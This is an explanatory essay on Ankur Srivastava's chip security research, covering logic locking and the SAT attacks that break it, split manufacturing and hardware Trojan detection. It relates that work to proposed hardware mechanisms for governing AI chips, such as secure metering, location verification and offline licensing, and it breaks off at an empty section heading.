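# Ankur Srivastava's chip security research and the governance of AI hardware

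## Srivastava's research and the 2025 report on governing AI chips

Ankur Srivastava is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Maryland. He works on chip security, which means protecting a chip's design, secrets and behavior from factories, competitors and anyone who obtains the finished chip. He directs the university's Semiconductor Initiative and Innovation and led its Institute for Systems Research from 2019 to 2024, according to his faculty profile, the University of Maryland's *Ankur Srivastava*. He joined Maryland in 2002, the year he finished his doctorate in computer science at UCLA. The University of Maryland's *Dr. Srivastava’s CV* lists publications mostly on power, heat and cooling until the 2010s, when security becomes a larger share. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers made him a Fellow for his security work. The University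 of Maryland's *Ankur Srivastava elected IEEE Fellow* lists his topics as logic locking (extra circuitry that makes a chip compute correctly only with a secret key), hardware Trojans (malicious changes hidden in a chip during design or manufacture) and side channels (unintended signals, such as timing, power use or heat, that reveal what a chip is doing or storing). Several of his projects are part of defense programs. In one, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, he and his colleague Gang Qu lead researchers who attack other teams' protections, according to the University of Maryland. Another, with Nvidia as a partner, aims to build security measures into future graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, according to the University of Maryland's *Srivastava Named Inaugural Director of Semiconductor Initiatives and Innovation*.

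Srivastava's one published contribution to AI governance is a May 2025 report, written with nine co-authors, on whether AI chips could help enforce rules about AI. The report, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025), uses the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" for a function built into AI hardware or its firmware that reports on, or limits, how the hardware is used. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that such mechanisms already block unauthorized apps on iPhones and let Google check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers (CNAS, 2024).

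### From designer to owner

An AI chip begins as a design, usually Nvidia's. The designer sends the layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to another company's design. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, using machines from ASML and a few other suppliers. Packaging then joins the processor to its memory, server makers build the package into servers, and a cloud company or AI developer connects thousands of those servers. The designer loses some control at each handover. The foundry has the whole layout, and the buyer has the physical chip for its working life, which O'Gara and colleagues put at around three years.

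Governments have taken an interest in this chain because it is narrow and because chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects that can only be in one place at a time. The chips that matter are also few. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

Governments cannot see where the chips go after they are sold. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, yet tens of thousands get past the controls each year, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told Reuters that the bureau enforcing the controls does not know which exported chips to investigate first. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require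 a location check on export-controlled chips.

The case extends beyond smuggling to verifying reports about AI development. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but a regulator has little besides the developer's word for that number. Rival states that agreed to limit AI development would have the same trouble checking each other's figures. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest that trustworthy reporting could spare more countries from export controls, though they concede that rolling back existing controls might take extremely high confidence.

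### The workshop and the four mechanisms

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organized the workshop behind the report in August 2024, with researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy. Aidan O'Gara of Oxford, Gabriel Kulp of RAND and Oregon State University, and Will Hodgkins of the Center for AI Safety are marked as equal contributors. The remaining authors are James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute and six academics: Vincent Immler, Aydin Aysu, Kanad Basu, Shivam Bhasin, Stjepan Picek and Srivastava. The report is closer to a research agenda than to a set of findings. It sketches each mechanism, describes some likely attacks and lists open questions, but contains no experiments.

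The mechanism they call verifiable training and inference (inference means running a finished model) starts with a secure meter. AI chips already count events such as memory accesses and arithmetic operations so that programmers can tune their code, but the user can reset those counters. A secure meter would keep the same counts where the user could not change them. The chip would also generate a pair of matched cryptographic keys, keep the private key inside and give out the public key in advance. It would sign each reading with the private key, producing a report called an attestation. Anyone with the public key could confirm that the reading came from that chip and that nobody had altered it on the way.

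O'Gara and colleagues want attestations for three purposes, each harder than the last. The easiest is counting computation. The second is distinguishing an AI training run from other work, which has to be inferred from signs such as the number of chips, their steady heavy use and the pattern of traffic between them. An owner could obscure those signs by adding irrelevant computation or splitting the job among data centers. The hardest is proving something specific, such as that a training set held no weapons data, without revealing the data. For this they would use trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read or change, but nobody yet knows how to do it well across the thousands of GPUs in a large run. A signature also proves only where a number came from, so a chip whose meter has been corrupted will still sign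 a false reading.

Even accurate meters would miss a large training run if the owner reported only half the chips. Verifiable cluster configuration addresses this by establishing how many chips share fast connections, and it could also cap the number. In the "fixed set" version, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod with fast connections inside it and only slow connections to anything outside. In the "adjustable cap" version, each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks its neighbors' identities before exchanging data, and enforces a limit on the number of connected chips that only an authorized body can change. Encrypting all traffic between chips would let whoever issues the keys decide which chips can connect. Nvidia's H100 already has encryption hardware for its link to the host computer, but it probably lacks the hardware needed to encrypt the faster links between GPUs.

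Under this mechanism, two clusters that look separate can still train one model if they regularly exchange averaged updates. An owner might therefore need to compromise only the few devices that connect the clusters, whereas most other mechanisms would require defeating every chip. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken the cap further, even without tampering.

Location verification uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server times the round trip. If that takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light; a reply in ten milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometers. Each server's measurement gives a circle, and the chip must lie where the circles from several servers overlap. Indirect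 routes and queues on the internet delay replies, which widens the circles. Fist expects country-level accuracy at best, though that may be enough for export control. The scheme fails if the owner can copy the private key, because a second device could then reply from somewhere else.

Offline licensing makes a chip stop or slow down unless it holds a signed permit for a set amount of computation. The steps, which O'Gara and colleagues take largely from earlier work by Petrie, go like this:

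- The license provider signs a permit that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows, for example, a certain count of clock cycles.
- The chip checks the signature against the provider's public key, which sits in memory that the owner cannot rewrite.
- It checks that the permit names its own built-in identity, and that the serial number is not an old one.
- It runs, and its meter counts. When the allowance is gone, the chip throttles itself until a new permit arrives.

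Intel already sells licenses that unlock features of some of its server chips. CNAS (2024) proposed operating licenses for AI chips in January of that year. The physicist and congressman Bill Foster supports time-limited licenses, as he explained in a talk (Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*).

The serial-number check depends on a counter that cannot run backwards. The counter must keep its value when the power goes off, or the owner could reset it to zero by cutting the power. Flash memory keeps its value but writes slowly and wears out, so it cannot record every arithmetic operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor that holds enough charge for one last save if the power fails. For rare events, such as activating a license, the chip could burn a tiny fuse each time, since a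 burnt fuse is hard to restore.

### When the owner is the attacker

Most work on chip security protects the user, usually from an outsider who wants to read the user's secrets, hijack the user's program or steal a design. O'Gara and colleagues observe that in governance, the person who has the chip is the one with a reason to cheat. That person keeps the chip in a private building and has plenty of time to open it.

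That change undermines much existing technology. Cloud companies use trusted execution environments to assure customers that the provider cannot read their data, but O'Gara and colleagues judge that today's versions are not physically secure enough for an untrusted operator whom nobody inspects. Much of the research on physical protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so any sealed box around it has to release heat while still keeping probes out.

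The report therefore separates several claims that people tend to run together. *Tamper-proof* measures make tampering impossible within the abilities and budget of any relevant attacker. *Tamper-resistant* ones price out some attackers but not all. *Tamper-evident* ones do not prevent an attack, but an inspector can notice it quickly and cheaply. *Tamper-respondent* ones react to it, for instance by deleting the chip's keys when someone opens the enclosure. (The authors slip once themselves and call self-wiping memory "tamper-proof".)

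Tamper evidence is of little use unless an inspector can enter the building. A tamper response needs no inspector, but it can go off by mistake. If each chip raised one false alarm in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 would lose two or three chips a day to false alarms. Whether an enclosure is tamper-proof or only tamper-resistant depends on the attacker, so the same one might stop a smuggler but not a state.

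*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) casts doubt on how far an AI chip can be trusted to police itself. It argues that security problems are "uniquely severe" when the same chip both runs and verifies the work, because tightening security may mean delaying or redesigning the whole product. It turns instead to separate verification hardware. One expert interviewed for it said that security researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module they had obtained, even though these devices are built specifically to guard keys. O'Gara and colleagues, however, recommend such modules to leave fewer parts to defend. They too raise the possibility of a separate monitoring component, partly because it would not slow the AI chip down.

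Changes to a chip's design can take years to reach production, and in the meantime the stock of chips without any governance mechanism keeps growing. O'Gara and colleagues therefore put a high value on mechanisms that could be added to existing chips through firmware. But these rely on parts that were not designed to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, so the mechanisms that are quickest to deploy are likely to be the weakest against a determined owner.

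### Privacy and the Clipper chip

O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that a chip that reports on its owner is a surveillance device. They cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in backdoor so that authorized government agencies could listen to encrypted calls. Privacy objections and technical weaknesses that could have led to leaks kept it from wide adoption. The authors expect people to view similar-sounding proposals with the same suspicion.

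Besides eavesdropping, they worry that reports about a training run might expose trade secrets or military work. Developers who feared leaks might race harder to stay ahead of them, which is the opposite of what the scheme is meant to achieve. An agency able to see into every large cluster, or to switch it off, could also abuse that power and would be an attractive target for hackers. Supporters of location checks consider some of these concerns overblown. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that chip operators already track each GPU's power use and temperature, which reveals more than a rough location would.

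As safeguards, O'Gara and colleagues would monitor only large systems of high-performance AI chips and exclude gaming cards. They would perhaps also confine monitoring to catastrophic or national-security risks, where a penalty after the fact would come too late. They would limit each disclosure to narrowly specified data, ideally with the owner's knowledge and consent. Changes to a mechanism could need approval from several countries, with chips rejecting any update that lacked it. They also propose publishing the mechanisms' designs, reviewing the rules at least once a year, and setting legal limits on officials, with recourse to the courts.

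Another suggestion is for chips to enforce agreed rules locally without reporting anything. This would help privacy but would not reduce the concentration of power, because whoever writes the rules would decide what the hardware will run. The report's best response to that problem is to require approval from several countries, which depends on those countries being able to agree.

### What can be attributed to Srivastava

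Very little in the report can be traced to Srivastava. Its passages are not attributed to individual authors, and he is not among the three equal contributors. The reference list includes work by Kulp, Petrie, Immler, Bhasin and Picek but none of Srivastava's papers, and the report does not mention logic locking, the subject of some of his best-known research. Readers can reasonably infer from his signature that he agrees these mechanisms deserve research and that their security is unproven, but not that he holds a particular view on a specific issue such as licensing.

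Srivastava does not appear to have addressed AI governance himself in any public talk, interview or later paper. O'Gara and colleagues had a ten-minute slot for the report at a workshop on technical AI governance in July 2025, but the program lists all ten authors without identifying the speaker. At a University of Maryland AI event, he moderated the panel on computational hardware, while a separate keynote covered export control. Any argument that applies his work on locks, Trojans and side channels to the governance of AI chips is therefore an inference from his technical papers.

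## Logic locking: chips that need a secret key, and how the locks fail

Srivastava's work on logic locking addresses the risk that a foundry, which has the whole layout, will make more chips than the designer ordered and sell the extras. Logic locking aims to make the extras useless. Before sending out the layout, the designer adds gates that depend on a secret key, so that a chip without the key gives wrong answers. When the chips come back, the designer activates each one by loading the key into the chip's protected memory.

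The smallest lock is a single XOR gate on one wire. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. One input is the wire's signal *x* and the other is a key bit *k*, so the output is *x* ⊕ *k*. The signal passes through unchanged when *k* = 0 and flips when *k* = 1, so the right key bit is 0. An attacker who could see the gate would guess this, so designers also use XNOR gates, for which the right bit is 1, and add inverters so that the type of gate does not reveal the bit. A hundred such gates allow 2<sup>100</sup> possible keys.

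The standard assumptions give the attacker two resources, which are listed in *Keynote* (Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues, 2019), a survey that Srivastava co-wrote. The first is the complete locked circuit, which a foundry can extract from the layout and a buyer can reconstruct by stripping a chip down layer by layer and photographing it. The second is an activated chip bought on the open market, which the attacker can use to get the correct output for any input. The only limit is that the attacker cannot read the key by probing the chip. The owner of an AI chip would fit this description well, having a working chip from the start.

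### The SAT attack

Nobody can try 2<sup>100</sup> keys one at a time. *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) describes an early shortcut, which was to pick inputs that carry a single key bit to an output while blocking the others. Designers countered it by placing the key gates so that they interfere with one another. In 2015, Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik published an attack that did not need to isolate any bit. It uses a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist.

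The solver looks for an input on which two possible keys would give different outputs. The attacker feeds that input to the activated chip and records the correct output, and the solver discards every key that would give a different one. In an example from Chakraborty and colleagues, a circuit has three input bits and eight possible keys. The input 000 eliminates four keys, 001 eliminates two more, and 010 eliminates the seventh, leaving the right one after three of the eight possible inputs. The solver adds each recorded output as a constraint that any remaining key must satisfy, so it never has to list the keys. It stops when all the remaining keys would give the same outputs on every input, which means any of them unlocks the chip.

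The attack broke most of the locks then in use. Xie and Srivastava (2017) report in *Anti-SAT* that, across six published methods of placing key gates, it unlocked an average of 86% of benchmark circuits within 10 hours, even when the lock added 50% to the circuit's area. In their own tests on six circuits with a conventional lock, the attack took at most 67 iterations and 18 minutes.

### The Anti-SAT block

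Conventional locks fall quickly because a typical wrong key gives wrong answers on many inputs, so each answer from the activated chip eliminates a large batch of keys. Yang Xie and Srivastava designed a block of circuitry for which each answer eliminates very few. It takes *n* signals from the circuit, written *X*, and 2*n* key bits in two halves, *K*<sub>1</sub> and *K*<sub>2</sub>:

*Y* = *g*(*X* ⊕ *K*<sub>1</sub>) ∧ *ḡ*(*X* ⊕ *K*<sub>2</sub>)

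Here *g* is a function with a one-bit output, *ḡ* is its opposite, and ∧ means "and". If the two halves of the key match, *g* and *ḡ* receive the same input and exactly one of them outputs 1, so *Y* is always 0. The designer XORs *Y* into a wire of the original circuit, where a constant 0 changes nothing. If the halves differ, *Y* becomes 1 for some inputs and flips the wire's value.

Now let *g* be true for a single input, as an *n*-input AND gate is. For any *X* the attacker tries, only one value of *K*<sub>1</sub> makes the first term true, and *K*<sub>2</sub> can then take any of the other 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 values. One iteration therefore eliminates at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 wrong keys. There are 2<sup>2*n*</sup> − 2<sup>*n*</sup> = 2<sup>*n*</sup>(2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1) wrong keys, so the attack needs at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> iterations. The block needs only about 4*n* gates, so each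 extra input signal adds about four gates and doubles the minimum number of iterations.

On an ordinary desktop computer, Xie and Srivastava found that a block with *n* = 14 took 16,383 iterations and 75 minutes to unlock, while one with *n* = 16 was still locked when they reached their 10-hour limit. The 16-signal block was easier to unlock when they connected it to random wires, whose values tend to be correlated. The attack then succeeded after 11,461 iterations on average, in under three hours.

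With *n* = 32, the key has 64 bits and the attack needs 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, iterations. At the pace of the 14-signal test, the same desktop would take about 37 years, and longer in practice because the solver slows down as constraints accumulate. The attack needs this many iterations because each wrong key corrupts only one of the 2<sup>32</sup> possible inputs to the block. But this also means the lock does little to stop piracy, since a pirate could sell a chip that goes wrong that rarely.

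Xie and Srivastava knew this and recommended adding a conventional lock to produce more errors. The added lock helps less than it seems to, because later versions of the SAT attack stop early and return a key that is right on most inputs. Such a key can undo the conventional lock and leave only the rare Anti-SAT errors.

### Cutting the lock out

An attacker may not need a key. *Y* is always 0 on an activated chip, so anyone who can find the block can replace its output with a permanent 0 and have a working circuit. In *Security Analysis of Anti-SAT* (2016), Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues reported a removal attack that succeeded on every variant of the block and broke circuits of up to 22,000 gates within two minutes.

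Xie and Srivastava responded in the 2017 version of their paper by hiding the block. They replaced parts of it and the surrounding circuit with small blank memories that the designer fills in after manufacture. They also ran wires from the block and the circuit through switches that connect them correctly only with an additional key. They proved that the extra key bits cannot reduce the SAT attack to fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> iterations. They did not prove that hiding the block prevents its removal, and their experiments did not include a removal attack on the hidden block. They acknowledged that hiding makes the chip larger and slower, and left finding a method with less overhead to future work.

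### Strong Anti-SAT and the trade-off

By 2021 Srivastava's group had begun studying how a wrong key affects a running program. In *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact*, Liu, Zuzak and colleagues (2021) simulated an 80386, a 1980s Intel processor design, with a lock on its multiplier. They used stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL), a leading rival method that lets the chip's designer choose how many inputs a wrong key corrupts. Whenever one of those inputs reached the multiplier, the simulator replaced the result with a random one. They ran nine general programs and five machine-learning image-recognition tasks.

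The neural networks tolerated many errors. To visibly reduce accuracy on the most error-tolerant tasks, the lock had to corrupt so many inputs that the SAT attack could break it in about 1,000 iterations, which take minutes.

Liu and colleagues then argued that every lock faces this trade-off. Let *γ* be the average wrong-key error rate, meaning the share of inputs that a wrong key corrupts. It is also the average share of wrong keys that one input exposes, since both figures count the same pairs of keys and inputs. An iteration on an average input can therefore eliminate at most a share *γ* of the wrong keys. If *λ* is the number of iterations, its expected value satisfies

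E[*λ*] ≥ 1/*γ*

For the 32-signal Anti-SAT block *γ* is 2<sup>−32</sup>, which gives the 4.3 billion iterations again.

This is weaker than a universal trade-off because the formula only sets a minimum number of iterations. When errors are rare, that minimum is high, and the attack will be long unless the solver happens to pick unusually revealing inputs. The minimum falls as errors become more frequent. With *γ* at one half, the attack takes at least two iterations, but it could still take far more. The formula also ignores how long each iteration lasts. A lock that contains a full encryption circuit can make the solver's individual steps extremely slow, although Liu and colleagues consider such locks too large for most chips.

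The argument that frequent errors shorten the attack is therefore empirical and rests on particular designs such as SFLL. In *ObfusLock*, Li, Zhao and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, also based on observing the locks built so far. These locks achieve at most two of three goals: resisting key recovery, hiding their structure and keeping overhead low.

The group's remedy, Strong Anti-SAT, keeps errors rare on average but puts them where they do the most damage. Some inputs reach a processor's multiplier more often than others. The weights of different neural networks, the numbers learned in training, follow similar distributions, so a few values turn up constantly. Liu and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network lost when each value was corrupted and chose a small set of critical inputs. Each wrong key corrupts one of the *m* critical inputs and, on average, about one other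 of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible inputs. The attack is expected to take (2<sup>*n*</sup> + *m*)/2 iterations. For *n* = 32 and *m* = 4 that is about 2.1 billion, and in the simulations the errors still disrupted both the general programs and the neural networks. Real attacks on small versions, with *n* = 14, took about as long as the formula predicts.

The formula assumes that the solver picks its inputs at random, and its result here depends heavily on that assumption. Together, the four critical inputs expose every wrong key, so an attacker who knew them all could finish in four iterations. Liu and colleagues reply that finding them would require watching the multiplier's inputs through the chip's test circuitry, which the designer can disable. That may be enough for general programs, but it is less reassuring for neural networks, because an attacker who knows that most models have similar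 weights could try the most common values first.

Strong Anti-SAT is also as easy to cut out as the original block. Liu and colleagues therefore designed a robust variant in which the main circuit gives wrong answers on the critical inputs and the locking block corrects them when it has the right key. If an attacker removes the block, the errors stay. The variant needs 0.73% more area than SFLL on average. But SFLL relies on the same idea, and Liu and colleagues note that other researchers had already located the altered inputs in many SFLL circuits.

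### Locks and attacks since 2025

Newer locks have had the same problem with structure. SCONE, presented in 2025, gives a circuit *m* extra inputs, each computed from some of the *n* original ones, so that an attacker would supposedly face 2<sup>*n*+*m*</sup> combinations. Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking*, pointed out that the original inputs determine the extra ones, so only 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations can occur. Where the chip contains the encoding circuit, they recovered the hidden encoding in every test, including one on an ARM processor design. This did not reveal the key. They also proposed a fix that withstood the attacks they tried.

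In *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025) argue that locks are vulnerable because designers add them to a finished circuit, which leaves traces that machine learning can detect. They propose encrypting the list of gates itself and adding a second circuit to correct the result. But they tested the idea only against attackers who have no activated chip, so the tests excluded the SAT attack and any attack by a chip's owner. Narrow testing is an old complaint in this field. In the critical review *Benchmarking at the frontier of hardware security*, Tan, Karri and many colleagues (2020), including Srivastava, found deficiencies in how researchers evaluate locks and set up a community contest to address them.

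The most instructive recent case for AI chips is STREAMLOCK, a lock that scrambles a circuit's outputs with a stream of bits from a cipher. The stream changes every clock cycle, so a given key and input have no fixed output and the ordinary SAT attack does not apply. A wrong key flips about half of the output bits. A lock can evidently cause heavy errors and still resist the SAT attack, at least if it falls outside the fixed-key setting of Liu and colleagues' theorem.

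None of this protected it from someone who could see the wiring. Tambe, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking*, observed that the wire just before each scrambling gate still carries the correct answer, so an attacker can tap that wire and ignore the cipher, however strong. They moved the scrambling gates inside the circuit, so that an attacker who did not know their positions would face more than 10<sup>45</sup> possibilities in the largest test circuit. An attacker who knew the positions could still undo the scrambling step by step. The move also failed to stop a stronger, SAT-style attack on wide circuits, which reveal many bits of the stream at once. That attack ran out of time when they limited the circuit to seven distinct bits per cycle.

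### Tying neural networks to keyed chips

Srivastava has also used keys to protect the AI model instead of the chip. In *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (2020), Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava trained a neural network using a secret key stored inside authorized chips. Each key bit controls whether the chip reverses the sign of one neuron's value before the neuron responds. The owner can publish the model because it works properly only on a chip with the key. They reported that accuracy dropped by 73 to 80% without the key across several networks and datasets.

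In *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues at Northwestern University showed how to recover such a key from a working copy. They find an input that puts one chosen neuron on the threshold between silent and active, then nudge the input each way. The direction that changes the network's output shows whether the key reverses that neuron. They work through the network one layer at a time and train a model to guess the bits this method misses. They conclude that this style of locking is insecure for deep neural networks.

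The same group then designed a replacement scheme for generative models, which produce text and images and are even harder to disable than image classifiers. In *LLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which removing a quarter of one language model's layers made it only slightly worse. When they applied Srivastava's 2020 scheme to four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, most configurations barely degraded the models, and on one model an attacker could recover the entire key.

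LLA identifies the few neurons that feed a model's unusually large internal values, on which its performance depends heavily. A small circuit in the AI chip shuffles these neurons' outputs unless it has the correct key. Beforehand, a mathematical rotation spreads the neurons' importance evenly, so an attacker cannot restore most of the performance by fixing only a few. Wrong keys made all four models unusable, and a 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1% to the computation. In attacks limited to two hours, Li and colleagues restored the positions of up to 86% of the protected neurons when there were 256, but no more than 38% when there were 8,192. They acknowledge that LLA works less well on very small models and that an attacker with enough computing power could train a substitute for the locked part.

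LLA stops people from running a particular model without an authorized chip, but it does not restrict what an authorized chip can run, which is what a regulator would want. The circuit passes values through in their normal order unless the chip is processing the locked part of a protected model, so an owner running an ordinary, unlocked model would not notice the circuit.

### What carries over to a license check

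These papers do not test license checks on AI chips, so the lessons for them are inferences. Offline licensing, which stops or slows a chip that has no signed permit, has one advantage over logic locking because the chip holds no secret unlocking key. The SAT attack solves for the secret value that a locked chip contains and needs in order to work. A chip that checks licenses needs only the provider's public key, so an attacker would have to forge a digital signature to create a false permit.

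The survey by Chakraborty and colleagues describes an activation scheme in which the designer encrypts the unlocking key separately for each chip and signs the result. Every chip uses the same underlying key, so an attacker who recovers it with a solver does not need to defeat the signature.

Removal is the more serious threat to a license check. After verifying a permit, the circuit has to send a signal that lets the processor run at full speed. An owner who could force that signal to its "permitted" value would need no permit, just as an attacker who taps STREAMLOCK's wires needs no key. This attack would be harder for an owner than for a foundry, which could alter the layout before making the chips. The owner would have to tamper with finished chips, perhaps one at a time. The designer could also make the attack harder by building in several redundant off-switches.

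A designer could also borrow the idea behind the robust version of Strong Anti-SAT and build arithmetic circuits that give wrong answers unless the license circuit corrects them. Removing the license circuit would then leave a faulty chip. But the correction would be a secret inside the chip, and the owner could try to work it out by querying a licensed chip. The errors would also have to be bad enough to ruin a neural network, and the experiments on the 80386 and on language models suggest that scattered errors often are not. Those experiments tested models that were already trained, and training might tolerate more errors or fewer. Stopping or slowing the chip instead would not depend on error tolerance, but the owner could still try to force the signal.

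## Attacks during manufacture and theft of keys from finished chips

A license check works only if the factory builds it as designed, and a signed report is credible only if nobody has copied its signing key. Srivastava's students worked on both problems years before the 2025 report, though they were concerned with piracy and espionage rather than AI governance.

### Dividing a chip between factories

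A foundry that cannot understand a design will struggle to copy it or sabotage a particular part of it. Split manufacturing divides a chip's fabrication among foundries so that none sees the whole design. Typically, an untrusted foundry makes the transistors and a trusted one adds the upper layers of wiring. The layout looks like a "sea of gates" to the untrusted foundry, according to *3D Integration* (2019). But design software arranges the transistors and wires together, so the layout still contains clues about the missing wires.

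Srivastava's group published its own version between 2015 and 2017. It uses 2.5D packaging, in which several dies (separate pieces of silicon) sit side by side on an interposer, a silicon base that carries the wires between them. Untrusted foundries make the dies with their advanced equipment, while a trusted foundry makes the interposer and assembles the chip. The fullest account is in *Circuit Design Obfuscation for Hardware Security* (Xie, 2018), a dissertation that Srivastava supervised.

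A foundry that makes one die sees only that piece of the circuit. If the foundries pool their files, they have every gate but still lack the wires that run between the dies. They can try to guess those wires with what Xie calls a proximity attack, which connects each output pin on one die to the nearest input pin on the other. The attack relies on the tendency of design software to put connected pins close together to save wire.

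Xie's software counters this in two stages. When it divides the circuit, it favors hiding wires that the chip's inputs can easily change and that strongly affect the chip's outputs, so that wrong guesses cause many errors. When it places the gates, it repeatedly runs the proximity attack on its own layout and penalizes arrangements in which the attack succeeds.

He simulated the process on eight circuits of 202 to 7,022 gates. With ordinary design methods, the attack recovered 20.13% of the hidden connections, and the reconstructed circuits got about 12% of their output bits wrong. With the new method, it recovered 0.27%, and 46.35% of the output bits were wrong. The ideal is 50%, which is equivalent to random guessing. Better placement alone cut the recovered connections to 0.22%, but the reconstructed circuits still got only 13% of their output bits wrong, because the wires hidden by an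 ordinary division had little effect on the output. The full method increased area by about 9% and total wire length by 17%.

These results cover only one attack, and a foundry might find a better one. Xie also assumes that other protections stop anyone from recovering the hidden wires by taking apart a finished chip. That is a large assumption for AI governance, because the owner may have thousands of chips to take apart.

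Many AI chips already use 2.5D packaging, but mainly to put memory next to the processor. One foundry still makes the whole processor, including any meter or license check inside it. To hide those circuits, the designer would have to divide the processor and accept longer wires in a product that customers buy for its speed. The designer would also need a trusted company to make the interposer and assemble the chip. If TSMC did that work as well, it would have both halves of the design, and few other companies could do it.

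Separate parts also create a new opportunity for theft. In *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider adding a dedicated processor to check how an AI chip is used. They warn that someone in the supply chain could divert chips before this processor is attached. Putting both on the same die makes this harder because the foundry prints them together, but split manufacturing would hide more of the design from the foundry.

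A trusted interposer might be more useful for metering. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020) describes an interposer whose own circuitry monitors untrusted dies, and demonstrates it in simulation on a 64-core design. In an AI chip, such an interposer could count the data moving between processor and memory, one of the quantities O'Gara and colleagues suggest metering. It could not directly count arithmetic operations inside the processor.

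### Finding a hardware Trojan

A foundry that understands a design can add malicious circuitry to it, known as a hardware Trojan. Many Trojans have a trigger, which responds to a rare event, and a payload, which does the damage. The chip behaves normally until the event occurs, so routine tests tend to miss the change. Other tests compare a chip's timing or power use with that of a chip known to be clean, but finding such a chip is difficult.

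Bao (2017), in *Hardware Attacks and Mitigation Techniques*, another dissertation from Srivastava's group, addresses this by stripping a chip layer by layer and photographing each layer with an electron microscope. His software divides the photographs into squares 800 nanometers wide and compares the shapes in each square with the designer's original layout, looking for missing material, extra material and shifts in a shape's center. Unlike ordinary reverse engineering, this method doesn't reconstruct the full list of gates, which is slow, needs experts and can miss a change in a transistor's size.

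No chip matches the layout exactly, so the software also has to learn the normal variation. It assumes that most squares are untouched and looks for outliers. It ignores isolated outliers but classifies the chip as altered if two or more are next to each other.

Bao tested this on six circuits with up to 122,559 gates. He added a component, deleted one, or doubled the width of a single gate, and the software classified every chip correctly. However, he used layout images with random noise added, not photographs of real chips. The results also depended on the settings. On a 283-gate circuit, the software missed every widened gate and more than 90% of the other changes when the setting was too lenient, and flagged every clean chip when it was too strict. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, so even a tiny rate of false alarms per square could overwhelm an inspector.

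Designers can make inspection somewhat easier. Bao found that changes are easier to see in some standard gates than in others. When he chose gates accordingly, the software caught about 17% more of the changes on average, but area increased by 8% and leakage power (the power a circuit uses even when idle) by 18%.

The method requires a trustworthy layout but not a clean chip. For an AI chip, Nvidia would have to show an inspector the layout, which contains some of its most valuable secrets. If someone inserted the Trojan during design, the layout would contain it too, so the comparison would not detect it.

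Inspection also destroys the chip, so Bao sees it mainly as a way to support other tests. An inspector could record a chip's timing and power use, open it to confirm that it has no Trojans, and then use the recording as a reference for chips that stay intact. But Bao notes that such measurements cannot detect small Trojans.

A clean sample says only so much about the chips that nobody opened. Suppose a share *f* of a shipment is altered and an inspector opens *n* chips at random. The chance that all of them are clean is about

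(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of the chips are altered, the inspector has to destroy 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only 0.1% are altered, a sample of the same size will contain none of them about three times in four. A shipment of 100,000 chips would then include 100 altered ones, which could be enough for an owner who needs to compromise only the few devices that connect two clusters.

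An inspector would need to open fewer chips if the foundry had altered the mask, the stencil it uses to print the circuit. Every chip from that mask would have the same Trojan, so opening one might expose it. To alter only a few chips, a saboteur would need a second mask or have to edit finished chips one at a time. But an inspector who lets the supplier choose the samples learns almost nothing about the other chips.

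Bao did not test meters or signing circuits, but a Trojan could make a meter skip counts after a rare sequence of instructions. The chip would then sign the low number with its genuine key. A Trojan in the circuit that generates the private key could be worse. It could limit the chip to a small set of keys known to the saboteur, who could then find the right one by checking each against the chip's public key, without physical access to the chip.

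The group has also looked for Trojans in working chips by measuring signals such as temperature, according to the University of Maryland's *Hardware Trojan Detection and Mitigation*. This could catch a Trojan that becomes active only after delivery. But Bao points out that such methods assume the monitoring circuitry is free of Trojans. A Trojan that merely skips counts might also produce too little heat to notice, especially in a chip that draws hundreds of watts.

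Petrie and Aarne propose a design that would not require trusting the AI chip's internal operation. They would place the checking processor in the path of the data entering and leaving the chip, possibly by modifying its network card. A company other than the chip's designer might be able to build it, and they want the design to be open to outside auditors. Inspectors would still have to check that processor for Trojans, but it could be far simpler than an AI chip.

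### Stealing the signing key

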